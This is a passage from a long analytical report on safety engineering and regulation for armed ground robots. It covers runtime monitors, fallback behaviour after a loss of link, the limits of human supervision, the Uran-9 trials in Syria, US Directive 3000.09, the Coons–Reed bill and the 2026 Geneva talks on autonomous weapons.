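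The main advantage is that engineers can concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the main controller changes. A unit that updates its driving software every few weeks could avoid much retesting, although worn brakes or a faster turret would still require new limits in the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

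Experiments provide some support for monitors. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, runtime monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced into the robotic system for grasping space debris. Another project used a monitor in a simulated warehouse to check the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker.

A monitor can check distances, speeds and angles with simple rules, but no such rule can establish whether a figure in a camera image is an enemy soldier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to perception. A separate laser scanner could, for instance, detect an obstacle where a neural network had reported clear ground, but the scanner could not tell a soldier from a farmer. Monitors are therefore much better at preventing collisions and shots outside a sector than at preventing shots at the wrong person.

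### Sensing, time and a safe fallback

A monitor needs trustworthy sensing, enough time to act and a fallback that is safe where the robot is. The first two depend on each other, as braking on mud shows. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the robot in the example needs 9.4 m to stop. A monitor set for firm ground would not trigger the stop until a person was 4.7 m away, and the robot would hit them at about 4.3 m/s.

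If the monitor and the main controller use the same camera, both can miss the same person. *Synergistic Simplex* describes using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce these shared failures. The monitor can also check that its data arrive on time and fall within a reasonable range.

The safest response to a failure in the monitor's sensors depends on the machine. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a system it relies on has failed, because a wrong reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A ground robot can usually stop, which is safer than driving on without a monitor.

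The monitor also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the monitor and that controller share an operating system, a crash of that system stops both and leaves the robot unprotected. Running the monitor on a separate computer with its own power supply helps.

Engineers normally prove in advance that the fallback is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Checking during operation allows more capable fallbacks, but some safe action still has to exist. Hobbs and colleagues give stopping as a fallback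 for ground vehicles, provided that they stop somewhere safe, which would rule out a railway line.

Deciding when to intervene remains difficult. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. The boundary depends on many variables at once. A safe speed, for example, depends on the combination of slope, grip, load and visibility. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the same problem for designers, who need a switching rule that is safe without sacrificing too much performance.

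Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too readily. During Auto GCAS development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements. They aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover, a figure based on tests of when pilots would pull up themselves.

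A monitor makes so many checks that even a low false-alarm rate can stop a robot often. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per million checks would stop the robot about once every 28 hours of driving, and one per 100,000 would stop it about every three hours. Crews who already write their own software could easily disconnect a monitor that kept stopping their robot under fire.

### What each limit reduces

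The harm from mistaken shots depends on how likely they are, the people within reach and the number of rounds fired before correction. That number depends on the ammunition aboard, M, and the delay, T. The harm from unintended movement depends on the collision energy, the distance travelled before correction and the people within reach. The table shows which of these quantities each limit lowers.

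| Limit | What it lowers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate arming and firing circuits | Chance of an accidental shot | One fault closes both circuits, or the crew leaves the gun armed |
| Mechanical turret stop | People within the gun's reach | The vehicle turns, or nobody fits the stop |
| No-fire sector in software | People within the gun's reach | The heading or position is wrong, or friendly troops move |
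| Speed limit | Collision energy and distance travelled during the delay | The vehicle slides down a slope |
| Area limit | People within the robot's reach | False satellite signals shift the boundary, or people enter the area |
| Reduced ammunition | Ammunition aboard, M | The first few rounds do most of the harm |
| Emergency stop | Delay before correction, T | The radio fails, or the stop cuts the motors but not the gun |
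| Human approval of each engagement | Chance of a wrong engagement and rounds fired per mistake | The operator approves out of habit, or the trigger circuit sticks |

If the gun has separate arming and firing circuits, it can fire only when both are closed. Suppose each closes by mistake on one mission in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both close by mistake on one mission in a million. But if a tenth of the faults affect both circuits, for example through water in a shared connector, both close on about one mission in 10,000. If the crew arms the gun at the start of the mission and leaves it armed, the risk of accidental firing is one in 1,000, because only the firing circuit has to close by mistake.

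US Army slides published by NDIA list inadvertent firing and erroneous firing as separate hazards. Two circuits help only with inadvertent firing, because both work as intended when an operator chooses the wrong target and deliberately fires at it.

Lowering a robot's top speed from 5.5 m/s to 2 m/s cuts its kinetic energy by 87% and the distance it covers during a five-second delay from 27.5 m to 10 m. But the robot then needs more than eight minutes instead of three to cross a kilometre of open ground, which gives an enemy more time to hit it. A limit that makes sense near an aid station may therefore be a poor choice on an exposed road.

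Carrying less ammunition limits harm only when correction is slow, and even a small load can be deadly. At Lohatla, by the official count, no more than 20 rounds hurt 24 people.

An emergency stop that relies on a radio message won't work if the radio fails. Engineers can instead have the operator's controller send a permission signal several times a second, and program the robot to stop if no signal arrives within a set time. If that time is half a second, a robot moving at 5.5 m/s would travel about 2.8 m before it began to brake. The drawback is that even brief gaps in the radio link can stop the robot.

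### The geometry of a no-fire sector

A heading error of angle δ moves the point of aim sideways by d tan δ at distance d. At 1,000 m, an error of 1° shifts it by about 17 m. If engineers allow for errors of up to 3°, the robot must not fire into a strip about 52 m wide just inside each edge of its permitted sector at that distance.

The margin takes up a larger share of a narrow sector than of a wide one. A 60° sector loses 10% of its width, a 10° sector loses 60%, and a sector of 6° or less disappears completely. Crews will therefore be most tempted to reduce the margin in narrow sectors, where it matters most because friendly troops are usually close on both sides.

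The 3° margin is also narrower near the robot. At 200 m it is only about 10 m, which a soldier can walk in seven or eight seconds. The margin allows for errors in the robot's heading but not for people moving, so the software would also need up-to-date positions for friendly troops.

A mechanical stop works without a heading sensor, but it turns with the hull. Suppose the stops let a gun turn 30° either side of straight ahead, and the robot faces north. The gun can fire on bearings from 330° to 30°, so it cannot fire at a friendly post at 50°. If the robot then turns 40° to the right to avoid a shell hole, the permitted arc becomes 10° to 70°, which includes the post. After a turn, the stops reliably protect only things that turn with the vehicle, such as its antenna.

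An interlock, which prevents two states from occurring together, can combine the two approaches. A lift's interlock, for example, prevents it from moving with its doors open. On a robot, an interlock could prevent the tracks from moving while the gun is armed, so a stop set for one position stays correct. But the robot could not then fire while moving, and a blast or a slippery slope could still turn the hull.

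### People as a safeguard

A person can approve each engagement in advance or stop the robot after something goes wrong. Scharre attributes the delay in stopping it to communications and to the time the supervisor needs to understand the failure and choose a response. Experiments in other fields give some idea of how long this takes and how often people miss the problem.

Marc Green's 2000 review of driving studies put braking reaction times at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expected to brake and 1.5 seconds for surprised ones. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots* gives the example of a robot-mounted weapon that fires 10 rounds per second. That weapon would fire about seven rounds in 0.7 seconds and 15 in 1.5 seconds. These counts are low estimates for a person stopping a robot, because the drivers were already in control of their cars.

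People who are only supervising take longer to respond. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A gun firing 10 rounds a second could fire 257 rounds in the time the slowest driver took, if it carried that many. Some drivers would surely have responded faster in an emergency. Even so, if an emergency stop were designed around the average operator, many slower operators would trigger it too late.

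Attention also fades during a long watch. In a wartime experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour. Watching a robot is more varied, but watching one guard an empty road all night may be nearly as monotonous.

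One operator can supervise several robots only if they rarely need help at the same time. In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance was significantly worse with 16. The results suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. If each ground robot needed a 15-second decision every two minutes, it would take up 12.5% of an operator's time, so five robots would stay below this limit and six would exceed it. The real number may be lower because ground robots, unlike missiles in flight, can get stuck and need extra help.

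An operator who approves each engagement doesn't have to rush to stop the gun, but still has to notice when the software is wrong. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested students on a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

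Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If operators missed wrong detections at the same rates, they would approve 3.5 wrong detections per 100 from software that was wrong half the time, and 0.3 per 100 from software that was wrong 1% of the time. The software's errors would fall 50-fold, but wrong approvals would fall only about 12-fold.

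None of these experiments tested soldiers approving shots. Soldiers might be more careful because a life is at stake, or less careful because they are tired and under fire. The experiments do show that requiring a person's approval does not make errors independent of the software. An army could measure the problem directly by disconnecting the firing circuit and inserting known false targets among the pictures soldiers review, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.

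Approval also depends on the security of the radio link. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, warns that in the worst case a cyber attack could let an enemy take control of a weapon. A robot that accepted a forged approval would fire with no friendly operator involved.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon. It weighs 12 tons, according to UNITED24 Media, which makes it slightly heavier than the Ripsaw M5. Russia tested it in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018.

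*Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives the most thorough English account of Anisimov's talk. It reports 17 losses of control lasting up to one minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. The designers had intended an operator to control the robot from up to 3 km away, but among low buildings the range was 300 to 500 m. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* gives the same figures. Both accounts rely on his talk, so their agreement confirms what he reported but is not independent evidence of what happened in Syria.

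The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* attributes the 19 losses of control to hills, buildings and other terrain that block the signal. Task & Purpose found it unclear what "loss of control" meant. Neither Bendett nor Defence Blog gives the number of missions or hours of operation, so we can't calculate a failure rate. They also don't say what the robots did during the losses or whether anyone was harmed.

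Anisimov reported other faults that affected safety. The cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure, and it could fire only while the vehicle stood still because the weapons and sights were not stabilised. Having to stop to fire was a serious weakness in combat, but it also made a moving Uran-9 less likely to fire its cannon in the wrong direction, much as an interlock would. Russia still formed a Uran-9 unit, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia’s Robot Army* (2021).

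### Stopping, returning, holding fire or continuing

The losses of control in Syria totalled at most 197 minutes, of which the two long ones could have accounted for up to 180. A response that suits a short loss may therefore be wrong for a long one. The table shows four possible responses for a robot like the Uran-9, using the off-road speed of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) that UNITED24 Media gives.

| Response | Loss of one minute | Loss of 90 minutes |
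|---|---|---|
| Stop | A short delay | The robot stands in the same place long enough for an enemy to reach it |
| Return along its own track | May regain the signal after a few metres | Gets back if the way is still clear |
| Hold fire | Cannot support nearby troops for a minute | Cannot support them or defend itself |
| Continue | Travels up to 400 m without supervision | Could travel 36 km if nothing stopped it |

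Holding fire is compatible with the other three. A robot that needs approval for each shot should hold fire automatically when the link fails. A robot that fires under supervision needs a separate rule to hold fire, because without one a lost link makes it a fully autonomous weapon.

Stopping works well when a robot loses its link briefly. A robot that stopped and waited for one minute would have regained its link in 17 of the 19 recorded cases, if it had stopped where the signal could return. But a robot that stops behind a building that blocks the signal may stay out of contact until it moves.

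Returning along the same path can restore a lost signal, since the robot had one there a little earlier. This is less useful against a jammer that covers the whole route. It also requires navigation that works without an operator and possibly without satellites. The slides published by NDIA list unsafe returns to base among the hazards of uncrewed systems. A robot might come back with a round stuck in a hot barrel, or run over soldiers who had moved in behind it.

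Continuing is hard to justify for an armed robot but may be the best choice for an unarmed one. A supply robot 50 m from a trench, with a clear path and good obstacle detection, might put fewer people at risk by finishing its trip than by waiting in the open for someone to fetch it.

A reasonable default for an armed robot that loses its signal would be to make the gun safe at once, stop, wait about a minute, and then go back slowly to the last place with a good signal. The one-minute wait comes from a single trial with 19 signal losses, so it is only a starting point. An enemy who learned the sequence could jam the robot at a chosen spot and mine the track behind it. Varying the wait would make this a little harder, but would also make the robot harder for its own crew to predict.

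### When a heavy vehicle stops in combat

Stopping is nearly always safe on a test range, where a fence keeps people away, nobody shoots at the robot and a recovery truck can collect it. In combat, a robot that stops can leave its cannon, ammunition and radio within an enemy's reach. Captured software and recordings could also reveal weaknesses that every robot of the same type shares.

This problem is worse for heavier robots because they are harder to move. Two soldiers could drag a 66 kg walking robot into a ditch or carry it away. Dragging a 12-tonne vehicle with locked tracks over firm ground takes a force of about 59 kN, equal to the weight of six tonnes. With the brakes released, it might take a fifth of that, which is still far more than a few soldiers could manage. A brake release on the outside of the hull would help an enemy as much as a recovery crew.

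A stopped vehicle can also block a narrow road or bridge for everyone behind it, including ambulances. Soldiers then have to wait under fire or go forward to move it. A calculation that counted only collisions and mistaken shots would omit their casualties, even though the robot's safety response had caused them. Anisimov recommended using such robots alongside other units, never alone, and keeping repair crews close by. That would speed up recovery, but it would bring people back into the danger the robot was meant to spare them.

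Planners can avoid some of these stops by marking places where a robot should not halt. Drivers do something similar when they wait to enter a level crossing until there is room on the far side. At 6.7 m/s, a robot needs about 30 seconds to cross a 200 m bridge. If it lost its link halfway, a rule could let it finish crossing with the gun disabled and stop on the far side. Engineers would then need evidence that it could drive the last 100 m without hitting anyone, which a successful emergency stop on a range cannot provide.

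## Official review rules and proposed assurance measures

Officials decide whether engineers' evidence about a robot's brakes, software and firing sector is enough to send the robot to war. In the United States, the main rule for that decision is Directive 3000.09, last known to have changed in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons of all kinds, from guided missiles to armed robots, and lists the requirements a weapon must meet and who has to approve it. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told reporters at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

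### Reviews before development and before fielding

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, and does not include tests, exercises or experiments. The table shows the main points the officials have to check.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
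|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training allow this |
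| Limits on attacks | The weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its operators intend, or else stops or asks for instructions | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security features are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
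| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a further review |

The test plans must establish the weapon's reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This is the same principle as requiring more failure-free trials from a machine that does more harm per failure, but the directive sets no failure rate, number of trials or scale of consequences. An under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

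The directive's definition of failure adds that minimizing risk means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not eliminating risk by never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon, but without a numerical threshold, two groups of officials could demand very different evidence for the same robot.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. A robot approved to guard a fenced depot would probably need another review before it patrolled a village, even if its code stayed the same. Smaller software changes do not require senior approval, but testers still have to check that they have not weakened any critical safety feature. If a robot gets new software every two weeks, whoever decides which changes are small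 largely determines how often senior officials review it.

### Exempt weapons and urgent waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel.
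- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and a legal review. The directive does not apply at all to mines or unarmed vehicles.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably covers most of the armed ground robots described so far. Software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and choose when to fire, as long as an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. The Fort Knox vehicles would qualify because a person approved each simulated shot.

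The exemption does not depend on how well the operator can judge. The directive requires understandable controls and trained operators, but sets no minimum time or amount of information for each decision. A robot therefore stays exempt even if its operator approves every cropped picture after a half-second glance. This is a considerable weakness, given how often people in experiments accepted wrong advice from automated aids.

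The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles has a different problem, because it depends on what the gun aims at, regardless of where its rounds might land. Suppose a robot the size of THeMIS uses a 12.7 mm machine gun to shoot down drones that attack it, while an operator watches but does not approve each burst. The drones are materiel, so the robot needs no senior review, but a bullet that misses can travel up to 6,500 m and hit someone the robot's sensors never detected.

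In "cases of urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four officials who take part in them. Breaking Defense noted that the waiver can cover either review or both. It does not cover the separate testing rules. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, so a robot deployed in an emergency could in principle stay deployed without a senior review after the emergency ends.

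### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That put the deadline at 3 September, consistent with the "early September" in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version or what it changed, so some of the 2023 requirements may no longer apply.

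A change to another Pentagon document suggests where the rewrite of the 2023 directive may be heading. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For a weapon, that would usually be a move from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. Under the 2023 directive, many weapons that made this move would lose their exemption from senior approval. The rewrite could keep that boundary, which would create more work for reviewers, or shift it so that more weapons are exempt from their review.

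A Pentagon official said in response to the report that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, which concerns future systems. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

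### The Coons–Reed bill

The Pentagon can easily rewrite its own directives. On 8 June, three days after the memorandum, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would put much of the 2023 text into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would sort autonomous weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk.

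This is close to the idea of matching assurance to harm, but it would hardly distinguish between armed ground robots. A 66 kg robot with a shotgun and a ten-tonne vehicle with a cannon can both kill people if they fail, so an autonomous version of either would belong in Level 2. The bill also requires no extra test or approval for Level 2 weapons. The levels are supposed to reflect how much human judgment a weapon needs, but the bill does not specify how much each level requires.

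In other respects the bill differs from the directive in both directions:

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who reviews | Three senior officials each time | One under secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
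| Exempt weapons | Need no senior review, but still need testing | Mostly fall outside the bill's review and testing rules |
| In an emergency | The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior reviews | The under secretary may waive the updated legal review |

The three-year limit would force officials to review a weapon again even if nobody had reported a change. This is useful when the enemy's methods change faster than the robot does, although three years is a long time in a war where new jammers appear within months. The new law would also require review of weapons approved or exempted under the directive. But a "substantially similar" variant would inherit the original's approval, so a series of small changes could add up to a large one without a new review.

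Testers would have to confirm that a change had not degraded critical safety features and examine any new operating state, much as the directive requires now. For example, if an update lets a turret track targets while the robot drives, tests on a stationary robot would not cover the new state. The Pentagon would also have to design and deploy these systems so that operators can disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

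The bill has ten exemptions, including ones for mines, unarmed vehicles and supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks. The most unusual would let the Secretary of Defense exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. It is sensible to allow that a machine might do better without a supervisor, but the exemption would also remove the bill's requirement for a way to deactivate the weapon, which an army would need most if the finding turned out to be wrong.

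The emergency waiver lets the under secretary "temporarily waive" the updated legal review "for longer than one year", which sets no maximum. This may be a mistake for "no longer than one year", which would set an enforceable limit.

### The Senate's defence bill and the test office

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy, on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that its provisions on autonomous weapons largely followed the Coons–Reed bill. The draft would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would also give more content to the vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", by requiring:

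- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data;
- ways to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic that the system used to select its targets.

Those records would help investigators tell a perception failure from a reasoning failure, as the Uber car's data did. Liang does not mention the two risk levels or the three-year limit, so it is unclear whether they remained in the draft.

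The committee also proposed a central repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The three SWORDS movements would have belonged in it, although nobody was hurt. Recording near misses is useful because they usually outnumber injuries. If a fault causes ten near misses for every injury, the first near miss will on average occur about ten times sooner than the first injury. Near misses can expose faults early only if units report them, and units in Ukraine have had little reason to report anything but success.

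The House committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department. In July, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would survive to final passage. It is unclear which of them, if any, are in the final 2027 act.

The Senate draft would rely heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing of American weapons. The director would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered a large cut to its staff in 2025. It is unclear whether Congress, which decides the final budget, has accepted the funding cut.

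If both proposals were adopted, the office would have more to check with a third of the money. It could still delegate tests to the Army, Navy and Air Force, but those services also want the weapons and have schedules to meet.

### CODiAQ's safety assessment

According to 24 Kanal, a safety review cleared CODiAQ for operational tests and combat evaluations. The Army does not appear to have published the review, which illustrates how little outsiders can learn about an individual case.

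The US Army normally distinguishes between two kinds of safety document. A safety release allows soldiers to handle a system in trials or training, and lists its hazards and the precautions they must take. A safety confirmation comes later and helps officials decide whether to field the system. Clearance for tests and evaluations sounds more like a safety release. If so, it would not mean that the Army considered CODiAQ ready for general use.

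Neither document is a senior review under Directive 3000.09. If a soldier chooses every target, CODiAQ counts as semi-autonomous and needs no such review. But Skyborne advertises the robot as autonomous. If it had a mode in which it selected and fired at targets by itself, the directive would require senior approval regardless of how often soldiers used that mode or what type of weapon the robot carried, unless an exemption applied.

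Under the directive, tests do not count as fielding, but putting a prototype into operational use does. The planned combat evaluations, which involve firing at a real enemy to find out how well a robot works, could reasonably be called either. The classification makes little difference for a semi-autonomous robot, but for an autonomous one it could determine whether the second senior review had to come before the first shot in combat.

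An outsider judging the assessment would need to know at least how many rounds the testers fired, what faults they found, what restrictions they imposed and which software version they examined. None of this appears in the public accounts cited here, and the Pentagon is unlikely to release it. A spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy is justified, because a list of the robot's weaknesses would help an enemy. But the Army could publish the number of trials and the types of hazard covered without revealing how to defeat the robot.

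### British rules

Britain's main rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They apply to military AI in general, not only to weapons, and put into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Senior officers in each major part of the ministry are responsible for compliance, and the amount of scrutiny depends on the assessed risk.

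British policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase resembles the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and is about as vague. Britain has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, so its rules, unlike the American exemptions, do not depend on whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A robot with AI target recognition would come under Britain's AI rules even if a soldier approved every shot.

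The other important difference is that a long-standing British defence standard, 00-056, requires a safety case. Directive 3000.09 requires much of the same evidence but does not prescribe that form. Like the American rules, the British ones appear to have no threshold for weight or weapons load.

### The Geneva talks

International rules specific to autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. States disagree about whether to add specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

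In September 2026, government experts met in Geneva to work on draft rules for weapons that use AI. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that on the last day, the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of requirements that such weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a human verify any target identified by AI before a strike. The Ukrainian outlet Glavcom adds that the changes took about 15 hours behind closed doors and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments. Both outlets rely on a Washington Post report, which drew on three people familiar with the closed sessions, so their accounts are not independent.

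The removal of "predictably" is odd given American policy, since the 2023 directive requires testing to show that weapons "function as anticipated". The United States may accept such a standard for itself but not want other countries to judge whether it has met it. Or it may have expected to weaken the standard at home as well. The reports do not show which explanation is right.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The convention's review conference took up the question in November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention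 works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

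For ground robots, the most useful ideas in these talks are limits on use. In 2023 the expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The accounts of the September deletions do not mention these limits, so they may not have been deleted.

The limits act on the same quantities that determine damage potential. Suppose a robot may operate for 30 minutes at up to 2 m/s, but must stay within 500 m of its starting point and may attack at most five vehicles, with five rounds each. It could otherwise travel 3.6 km from its starting point in that time, but the boundary limits its search to an area of about 0.8 km². It can fire at most 25 rounds, even if it carries 200. If the limits work, they reduce the potential harm whether the robot weighs 66 kg or ten tonnes, although they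 would not stop it from mistaking an ambulance for an enemy truck.

### Speed against caution

The strongest reason for quick approval is that soldiers may die while officials deliberate. Hegseth made this case on 30 September, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon aims to have the command working by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners want to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*).

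An army soon learns from combat whether a robot is useful, but it may have bought thousands of them before a fault that occurs once in 5,000 missions kills someone.

A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows what faster approval could look like, though it applies only to systems that defend against drones. Approvers must treat delay as an operational risk, and they can give interim approval when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days.

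Much of this is reasonable. A second review of an identical machine doing an identical job adds little, and leaving a review waiting for three months does not make anyone safer. But ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memorandum requires an official who refuses a request to sign an explanation, and neither account mentions a similar duty for one who approves it. Officials who are unsure may therefore find it easier to approve.

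A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots would prevent one casualty every 10 days. A 90-day review then costs nine casualties. Let q be the chance that the review finds a fault that would otherwise cause harm, and L the number of people that fault would hurt. The review prevents more casualties than it causes if

q × L > 9

If a shared software error would make every robot hurt one person, L is 100, and a 90-day review is worthwhile if it has more than a 9% chance of finding the error. If the review took 10 days, a 1% chance would be enough. But if the error would hurt only two people, a 90-day review would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to find it. Fast, thorough reviews are therefore worth funding, and long ones are easiest to justify when many machines share the same software.

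The calculation treats all casualties alike, which critics of quick approval would dispute. Faster fielding mainly protects soldiers, while civilians may bear much of the risk of a mistaken shot. According to Glavcom, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that weak rules on autonomous weapons would mean more civilian victims and less accountability. The ICRC is concerned that people cannot reliably predict or limit what such weapons will do, which makes it hard to comply with the law that protects civilians. Both objections are to autonomous weapons in general and apply less to a remotely controlled robot.

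### Whether any rule depends on weight or weapons load

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Coons–Reed bill uses mass, speed, calibre or ammunition carried as a criterion. The proposed international limits on target, time, area and scale do not use mass either. Under the directive, the consequences of a weapon's mistakes determine how much testing it needs, while its autonomy, targets and intended use determine whether it needs senior approval. A heavy vehicle with a cannon might well face stricter testing, but only because reviewers expected its mistakes to do more harm.

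The directive also gives the least coverage to crushing accidents, where a robot's weight matters most. Its test of consequences concerns unintended engagements, which do not include a ten-tonne robot rolling over a sleeping soldier. Such accidents come under the general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which the directive requires developers to follow. If the same vehicle carried no weapon, the directive would not apply to it, although it could crush someone just as easily.

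The Coons–Reed bill is broader on this point because its levels refer to any risk to life if the system fails. An autonomous armed robot that might run people over would count as Level 2 even if its gun were perfectly safe. Unarmed vehicles would still be exempt.

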